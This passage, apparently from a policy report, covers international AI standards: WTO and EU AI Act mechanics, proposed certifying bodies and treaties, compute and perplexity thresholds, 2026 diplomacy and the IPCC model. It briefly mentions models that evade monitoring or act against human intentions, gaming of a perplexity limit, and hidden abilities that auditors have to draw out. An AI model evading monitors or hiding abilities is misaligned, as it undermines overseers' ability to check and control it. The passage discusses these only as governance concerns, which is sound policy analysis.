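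The case ended in a settlement in July 2003, 28 months after Peru's request, according to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Trade Description of Sardines*. The European Commission's new rule, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003), accepts one of the four Codex options by allowing the word "sardines" together with the species' scientific name. Peruvian exporters can now label their tins "sardines *Sardinops sagax*", but still can't use "Peruvian sardines" because the Commission considered geographic names not distinctive enough.

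Europe's legal duty came entirely from the WTO agreement, since Codex had no power to compel it. That duty is in one respect stricter than ICAO's opt-out rule, because a WTO member that departs from a relevant standard may have to defend its reasons before a panel. Codex can adopt standards without consensus, so a narrow majority can create consequences for governments that voted against them. In 2012, for example, it adopted residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

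An AI standard could work in the same way for a product that contains AI, such as a robot or a medical scanner. But the agreement on technical barriers doesn't cover services, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. The WTO's treaty on services has much weaker wording on standards. The standard would also have to come from a body open to all WTO members, as the Appellate Body held in a 2012 case about tuna labels. A standard written by a closed group of leading AI states would therefore probably not qualify. Even if it did, another government would have to bring a case and show that the standard was suitable for the regulator's objective, which would be difficult if that objective was national security. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that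 loses before a panel can often delay the result by appealing.

### The EU AI Act: presumption of conformity

Domestic law can give legal force to a standard without any trade dispute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but states many of them in general terms. For instance, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The detail is to come from harmonised standards, European standards that the European Commission requests for use with a particular law.

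Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The company with the recruitment software could ignore the standard, but it would then have to show in some other way that it complies. If it follows the standard, a regulator who suspects a violation has to rebut the presumption. The difference is larger for some biometric systems, because a provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards or their official substitute must use an outside assessor instead of checking its own system.

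An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The international standard lets an organisation manage risk according to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate quality management standard.

The standards have taken much longer to write than the Commission planned. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they published the quality management standard that month and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include large language models.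 It directs companies to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Most other parts of the Act kept their general start date of 2 August 2026.

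| High-risk AI systems | Original start date | Start date as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. The postponement also shows a weakness in relying on outside bodies for the detail of a law, since companies were about to face obligations without the standards that were supposed to explain them. The Commission had an alternative, because Article 41 allows it to write "common specifications" with the same legal effect when suitable standards are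 not available.

### Criticisms and the standards bodies' replies

Critics often say that technical committees end up making moral and political decisions. To write a standard for recruitment software, experts may have to choose a measure of fairness and decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. Engineering knowledge can show what each choice would do, but it can't determine which is right. This matters more once a law attaches consequences to the standard, because the choice then affects people who had no part in making it.

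Access to the process is also limited. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the European AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards bodies also normally charge for their texts. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them.

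Large companies and well-organised states have more influence because they can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Giving each country one vote does not remove this advantage, since the people who attend write the draft and many countries don't take part. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, when ISO had members in more than 160 countries.

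China has organised its participation particularly well. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn ITU's benchmarking Recommendation into a testing system. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines). Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, which suggests that Western companies are absent partly by choice. Influence also differs between bodies, as the American secretariat of SC 42 shows.

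The standards bodies replied to some of these criticisms at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists earlier joint meetings in New Delhi in October 2024 and Geneva in July 2025. The bodies had also opened a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

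In Seoul, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement with four commitments, which ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces in full. They promised to consider the social setting of AI use as well as the technology, to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to include a wider range of participants, and to work with companies on training and expertise in countries that lack them. The first two commitments respond to the criticism about value judgements, and the other two to weak representation. However, the statement contains no deadlines, money, changes to voting rules or commitment to work faster. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) called it the latest in a string of international overtures.

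Attendance in Seoul was fairly narrow. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), issued on the opening day. ITU later counted about 270 people from 49 countries, roughly a quarter of its member states.

More concrete work followed at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. Its organisers launched the group on embodied AI, another group on verifying the identity of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), and an international initiative to develop the testing system. The summit also introduced an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It had no members from civil society or universities, and critics objected in an open letter. The commission's membership makes the Seoul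 promise of wider participation harder to believe, although it doesn't directly break that promise, since the commission doesn't write standards.

In Geneva, officials defended standards mainly as the form of cooperation still available. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, said that consensus has become much harder to reach, but argued that following international standards gives companies credibility and access to markets. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, AI standards will have to get their legal force from trade agreements and laws such as the AI Act, and that force will vary between markets.

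## Proposals for binding standards on frontier AI

Companies can ignore existing international AI standards unless the law in a particular market makes them binding. Researchers have proposed bodies that would set minimum rules for frontier AI and give states strong reasons to apply them, but no such body exists yet. The proposals differ on whether the body should deal with governments or examine AI developers directly, and all need a way to decide which models the rules cover.

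### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the most detailed designs. It proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards for regulating frontier AI and certify the states that meet them, but not companies or models. To qualify, a state would need to have the standards in its own law and a regulator capable of enforcing them. Members would restrict trade in AI with uncertified states.

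The design covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development takes place, and they expect military arms control to be slower. A government could therefore build a dangerous model in a military laboratory without breaking any standards.

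The standards could take many forms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, every certified state would have to issue three kinds of licence:

- Each frontier model would need a licence if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training method, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
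- Each company that trains such models would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- Large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need a licence too. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and they would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The data centre licence makes the other rules easier to enforce, because a company training a model secretly would need its own large data centre or an operator willing to break the law.

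Members would allow imports of AI products only if all the AI in the products' supply chains came from certified states, and they could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified states. Each member would impose these trade restrictions through its own law, so the organisation would not need the power to punish anyone. Trager and colleagues point out that it would not need special treaty powers either. Its standards would bind states in practice, because a state that ignored them would lose access to markets and chips.

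A member might still be tempted to keep trading with an uncertified state and leave enforcement to others. To prevent this, the organisation could make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of each member's own certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. However, fewer governments might join on these terms, and if a large market left, other members might follow.

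Trager and colleagues say the organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board would include states with and without frontier AI companies, along with technical experts and civil society. Leading AI states might get reserved seats, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

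The need to protect secrets is a major reason for certifying states. International inspectors who examined a leading laboratory could learn how to build its models, and a rival government might use the inspections to get that knowledge. Under this design, the home country's regulator examines the laboratory instead. A state without the money or expertise for its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The people who write the standards may also need to know about the newest methods, so some risk remains. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as showing the material to only a few staff, but they expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

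### What comes from ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force

The design takes its division of labour from ICAO, with the organisation auditing governments and other states deciding on any restrictions, as they did with Thailand. Like ICAO, the AI organisation would also help weak regulators improve.

The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. Its standards are 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks must identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional partner bodies.

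Experts from other countries periodically evaluate each state. They check whether its laws match the recommendations and, separately, whether the laws work, by judging the state against eleven outcomes. For example, a state may have a good law on confiscating criminal profits but rarely confiscate any. If the weaknesses are serious enough, FATF can put the state on one of two public lists. States on the "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems by set dates under closer monitoring. FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to transactions with states on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022 and left it in February 2024 after completing its action plan.

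FATF does not impose fines, but banks and investors react to its lists. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Trager and colleagues borrow FATF's idea of judging a whole national system by its results, which would expose the kind of gap between law and practice that ICAO's audits found.

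This pressure is less certain to work for AI. Banks have to check international payments, but no similar intermediary checks online access to a foreign model, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import rule would be especially hard to apply to ordinary products. A customs officer inspecting a car could not tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to help design it. Controls on chips look more practical, because few companies make the most advanced ones.

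### A treaty with the power to pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, ends by proposing a different design, a conditional AI safety treaty. States would agree on a compute threshold, the amount of computation used in training above which a model needs strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have created to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

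The treaty would regulate developers much more directly than Trager's organisation, which can only withdraw a certificate from a developer's government. It would also allow intervention before a model is finished. But a government would have to accept that a network including other countries' institutes could stop its own leading company. The United States and China would probably find that harder to accept than an audit of their regulators.

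### One standard from draft to enforcement

Suppose the members of Trager's organisation want to stop companies from releasing models that can break into computer networks without human help. A standard might go through the following steps.

1. The organisation's technical staff write a draft with national regulators, companies and academics. It requires an independent evaluator to test each new frontier model on a simulated company network before release. If the model takes control of the network, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the test.
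2. The board adopts the standard. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus without fixing a rule. Under consensus, one state with a leading AI company could block the test.
3. Each member changes its law. The test becomes a condition of the licence for a frontier model, and the regulator gains the power to see the results, delay a release and impose penalties.
4. The evaluator tests the model, and the national regulator reviews the evaluator's work. The organisation then audits the regulator. It asks whether the law contains the test, whether the regulator has qualified staff, and whether it has in fact held back models that failed.
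5. If the safeguards don't work, the regulator refuses permission for release. A developer that releases the model anyway faces a penalty and may lose its licence. If the regulator fails to act, the organisation can withdraw the state's certificate, and other members then restrict trade with that state.

The conditional treaty would shorten the last two steps. The safety institutes would oversee an audit of the model itself and could order a pause without first showing that a national regulator had failed.

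Speed matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Withdrawing a certificate months later may deter other governments from being careless, but it will not undo the release. A rule about release also does not cover models that the developer uses only internally or that someone steals before the test. Trager's licences address part of this problem because they apply from the start of training and include security requirements.

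Testing is another difficulty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls the evaluation of AI models an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a task can change the result, and no one can anticipate every dangerous use. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Experts also disagree about what a test result should lead to. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might defeat a simulated network with no defenders but fail against a real company. Righetti therefore wants tests realistic enough to persuade policymakers to intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence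 of safety. After an inconclusive test, a model would be allowed through if regulators had to prove it dangerous, but held back if developers had to prove it safe.

### Compute thresholds

A standard for frontier AI also has to define "frontier". Most proposals set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More computation has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, and the chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Supporters treat the threshold as a first filter for selecting models that need a closer look.

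The thresholds vary greatly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares those in several laws with those proposed by Trager, Miotti and Wasil, the campaigner Tolga Bilge and the group PauseAI.

| Law or proposal | Threshold, in operations | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International restrictions on training |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory could develop the model; a complete ban from 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
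| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ (an example) | A national licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | International regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | State safety requirements |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a tenth, a threshold of 10²⁶ has to fall to 10²⁵ to cover models with the same ability. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review their thresholds at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. An AI organisation would need a much faster procedure than ICAO's to keep the threshold up to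 date.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well Anthropic's successive Claude models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that covered only models trained with at least that many operations would have missed them.

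*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic accepted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a later Californian law, but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a training run.

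Other leading models use far more computation. Our World in Data, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure for any model. A single threshold can therefore treat two companies at the frontier very differently. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of these are among the newest. An international body could not rely on public estimates and would need reports from developers and a way to check them.

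In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the Anthropic figures. Many proposed agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If efficient developers need less computation than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train one. Another user replied that the disclosure concerned "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may still exceed 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a lower threshold would bring many more data centres and companies under inspection and raise the cost of checking them.

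### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the computation that went into it. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

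Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads a text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the calculation uses the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(p) over all tokens

Perplexity = e^loss

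For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, its perplexity is 2, which is better. Perplexity measures the result of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more computation. This avoids one weakness of a compute threshold.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that Pachocki's measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model then practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures, which come from Anthropic's composite score of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored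 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without making the model weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

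Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, illustrate the second objection with an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on normal text is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick easily. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

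Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in force, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. They still support the proposal, provided that a competent third party judges compliance, because even a temporary limit would provide more time and later amendments could improve the standard. Pachocki did not name a third party, but an international standards body could take on that role if companies gave it enough access.

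Kaplan would add three measurements to perplexity: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also prioritises tracking how much of the work on new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measure the danger more directly, but most are available only after training, so they suit a rule about release, like the network test, better than a licence required before training. A workable standard would probably use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which developers must report and be tested, and the test results to decide which models need stricter controls.

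### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something close to a body of this kind. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The list of supporters dated 21 September included leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. A day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries.

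The verb "explore" does not commit anyone to founding anything, and the text does not specify who would define the thresholds. The larger weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements with companies. In October 2026 the White House and several leading developers published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

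Britain has chosen another forum, the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the group. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which makes it a good place to seek an agreement among the main powers. But it has no treaty or permanent staff, so another body would have to write and check any standards its leaders agreed on.

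Some companies have asked for more than the US government is offering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 that the company would slow down, and argued that frontier AI needs national and international standards. OpenAI also wants the US government to lead work on global rules for AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

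The same article describes a private alternative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and can overrule it. Without similar oversight, the new authority would depend on its members being willing to obey it. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in September.

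A partial compromise followed in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta were not on the list, which remained open. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies would comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration relies on existing networks of evaluators rather than creating a new organisation, but it could still supply the common test methods that a certifying body would need.

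In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the speeches at the UN, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted faster action, and argued that the urgency required practical solutions.

### A US-led body, a club or a universal organisation

Since the largest powers disagree, supporters of binding standards have to decide which states to start with. Trager and colleagues see clear advantages in a club of aligned states. A smaller group can agree sooner, and its members are more willing to share sensitive information. The club could then use access to its markets to attract others. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the design by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the regime might begin with "just a few major players". FATF is an encouraging precedent, because a few rich countries wrote its first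 standards and most of the world later adopted them.

American leadership would make such a club much stronger. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its laws could cover most frontier AI development outside China. It also controls exports of the most advanced American-designed chips, and the trade restrictions would depend on those controls. Without the United States, the club would have to rely on the size of the European market and on a few critical suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

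Relying on the United States leaves other countries exposed to its domestic decisions. On 12 June 2026, after an American export control decision, Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users until 1 July. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary answering questions from parliament, confirmed that Dutch and European users had suddenly lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europe had no say in and could not appeal. A US-led organisation could reduce this risk if its rules obliged the United States to consult members before cutting them off, but the United States would have to accept a limit on its own export controls.

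The main arguments for a universal body concern legitimacy and China's participation. States are less likely to apply a standard they had no part in writing, and a standard set by a club without China would leave Chinese developers free to release models that users everywhere could download. If the club denied China chips and market access, China might build a rival system of standards instead of seeking a certificate. A closed club would also be in a weaker position in trade disputes, because WTO law gives special status only to standards from bodies open to all WTO members. However, a universal organisation would have to accommodate governments that don't trust one another with technical information, and consensus decisions could produce very weak rules.

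Trager and colleagues regard the two approaches as compatible. All states could apply a basic set of standards while a smaller group added stricter ones. Under this arrangement, every member could require the network test and report serious failures, while the smaller group shared the detailed attack methods that evaluators need. This would protect the most sensitive information, but the basic rules would still need both the United States and China, and by late 2026 neither had agreed to them.

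## The IPCC: how governments and scientists agree on a report

Governments that can't agree on binding standards for AI may still agree on a report, because a report doesn't oblige anyone to change a law. At the IPCC, scientists write the reports on climate change, and governments approve the summaries sentence by sentence. This makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later, but it also gives each of them a chance to remove text it dislikes.

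### A mandate to assess, not to prescribe

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 without a founding treaty. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed its task of providing "internationally co-ordinated scientific assessments" of the size, timing and effects of climate change and of "realistic response strategies". The Assembly also asked, in the same resolution, for recommendations on what a future climate convention might contain, so the panel's first task was more political than its present one.

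Under its current principles, the IPCC's role is to assess the information relevant to human-caused climate change, its effects, and the options for limiting or adapting to it (IPCC, 2013). Its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may examine facts relevant to a particular policy. For example, authors can report how much a carbon tax would probably reduce emissions, but they can't recommend the tax.

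Any member state of the UN or the WMO can take part, and nearly all have. Their delegates meet as the Panel, which takes the major decisions, and elect a Bureau of scientists to oversee the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and adaptation to them, and mitigation (reducing emissions). Members must try to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a matter of procedure, they can vote under the WMO's regulations. If they cannot agree on the content of a report, governments can have their differing views recorded.

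### One assessment cycle, step by step

The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure for a report in detail. The main steps are as follows.

1. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead and agrees on the scope, schedule and budget. Disputes can begin here. *Governmental approval*, an academic chapter on this process, notes that governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.
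2. Governments and observer organisations propose authors, but the scientists who lead each working group choose them and can add others on the strength of their publications. They must aim for a range of views, a mix of experienced and new authors, and a balance of regions and genders.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks.
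4. Experts and governments review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors take the comments seriously. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
5. The leaders of the working group prepare a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment on it in writing.
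6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.
7. Governments accept the full report. Acceptance means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, not that they have agreed on each sentence. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but they may have to adjust them to match the approved summary.

After the three working groups finish, a smaller team combines their findings in a Synthesis Report, and the Panel approves that report's summary line by line too.

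The sixth cycle began with the election of a new Bureau in October 2015 and ended with the Synthesis Report in March 2023, almost seven and a half years later. It also produced three special reports, much smaller than the main ones, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice.

| Sixth-cycle report | Published | Authors and review editors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
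| Physical science | August 2021 | 234 | More than 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Effects and adaptation | February 2022 | 270 | More than 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Mitigation | April 2022 | 278 | More than 18,000 | 59,212 |

The authors therefore had to answer almost 200,000 comments. This makes it unlikely that a major objection goes unnoticed, but also slows the process. AI changes too quickly for such a slow cycle, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is meant to report every year.

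The IPCC runs on less than ten million Swiss francs a year. Governments make voluntary contributions to a trust fund, and the Panel has to approve the budget. IPCC (2025), a document for that year's session, contains an approved budget only for 2025, with a forecast for 2026 and an indicative figure for 2027. The true cost is much higher, because the reports' authors work unpaid and some governments fund the offices that support the working groups. The IPCC also depends on a few donors. The United States has historically been one of the largest, and in January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC.

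### Calibrated language

Climate scientists are far more certain about some findings than others, and ordinary words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers. The IPCC therefore requires its authors to use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. One scale expresses likelihood:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
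| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale expresses confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. For instance, they can express high confidence when several independent types of study point to the same result, but only low confidence when they have a few conflicting studies. Authors normally use the likelihood scale only when they can estimate a probability from measurements, models or expert judgement.

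Readers can use the scale to follow a finding over time. In 2001 the IPCC considered it "likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming. This became "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 the IPCC no longer needed a probability and called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

Readers do not always understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one expressed. The answers were consistently too close to 50%, so "very likely" seemed less certain to the volunteers than the IPCC meant it to be. They did better when the sentences included both the words and the numbers, which an assessment of AI could easily do too.

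### Line-by-line approval: Berlin, 2014

In an approval session, delegates see the draft summary on a screen and review it sentence by sentence. A government can propose a change, and the authors say whether the new wording still fits the evidence in the full report. Small groups work on the hardest passages outside the main room. *Politics of approval* describes this as governments' last chance to influence the meaning of the text, and notes that the final draft often reaches them only a day or even an hour before the session opens.

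The session on the fifth cycle's mitigation report, held in Berlin in April 2014, is one of the best documented. Figures in the draft summary grouped countries by World Bank income category and showed that upper-middle-income countries, which included China, Brazil and South Africa, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. Several developing countries objected. The UN climate convention uses a 1992 list to separate developed countries from the rest, and governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement. A new grouping in an IPCC summary might have strengthened the case for asking more of middle-income countries. The delegates could not agree, so they removed the figures and the related text.

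The scientists disagreed about whether this was political interference. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha answered that no way of grouping countries is neutral. For example, a chart of recent growth in emissions makes China look most responsible, while a chart of emissions per person since 1850 makes the United States and Britain look worse. On this view, governments had noticed a value judgement that the scientists had missed.

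The section on international cooperation fared worse. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the underlying chapter, wrote in an open letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text. They cut any passage that made even one government uncomfortable, and what remained contained little that a policymaker could use.

All of this material stayed in the full report, and the income figures also stayed in its technical summary, but far fewer people read those documents. In return, the governments present accepted that emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in the previous three decades, and that a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C would require cuts of 40% to 70% by 2050. Their diplomats could then hardly dispute either statement in the treaty talks the following year.

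Berlin was an extreme case. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final summaries of the fifth cycle and found that the texts generally grew during approval, often because delegates had asked for clarification. The procedure is still biased towards omission, because authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence but governments can block a true statement. The summaries are therefore reliable in what they contain and weakest on politically sensitive questions, such as which countries should do more. A summary on AI approved in the same way would probably say little about which companies or states were taking the greatest risks.

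### How much influence the reports have had

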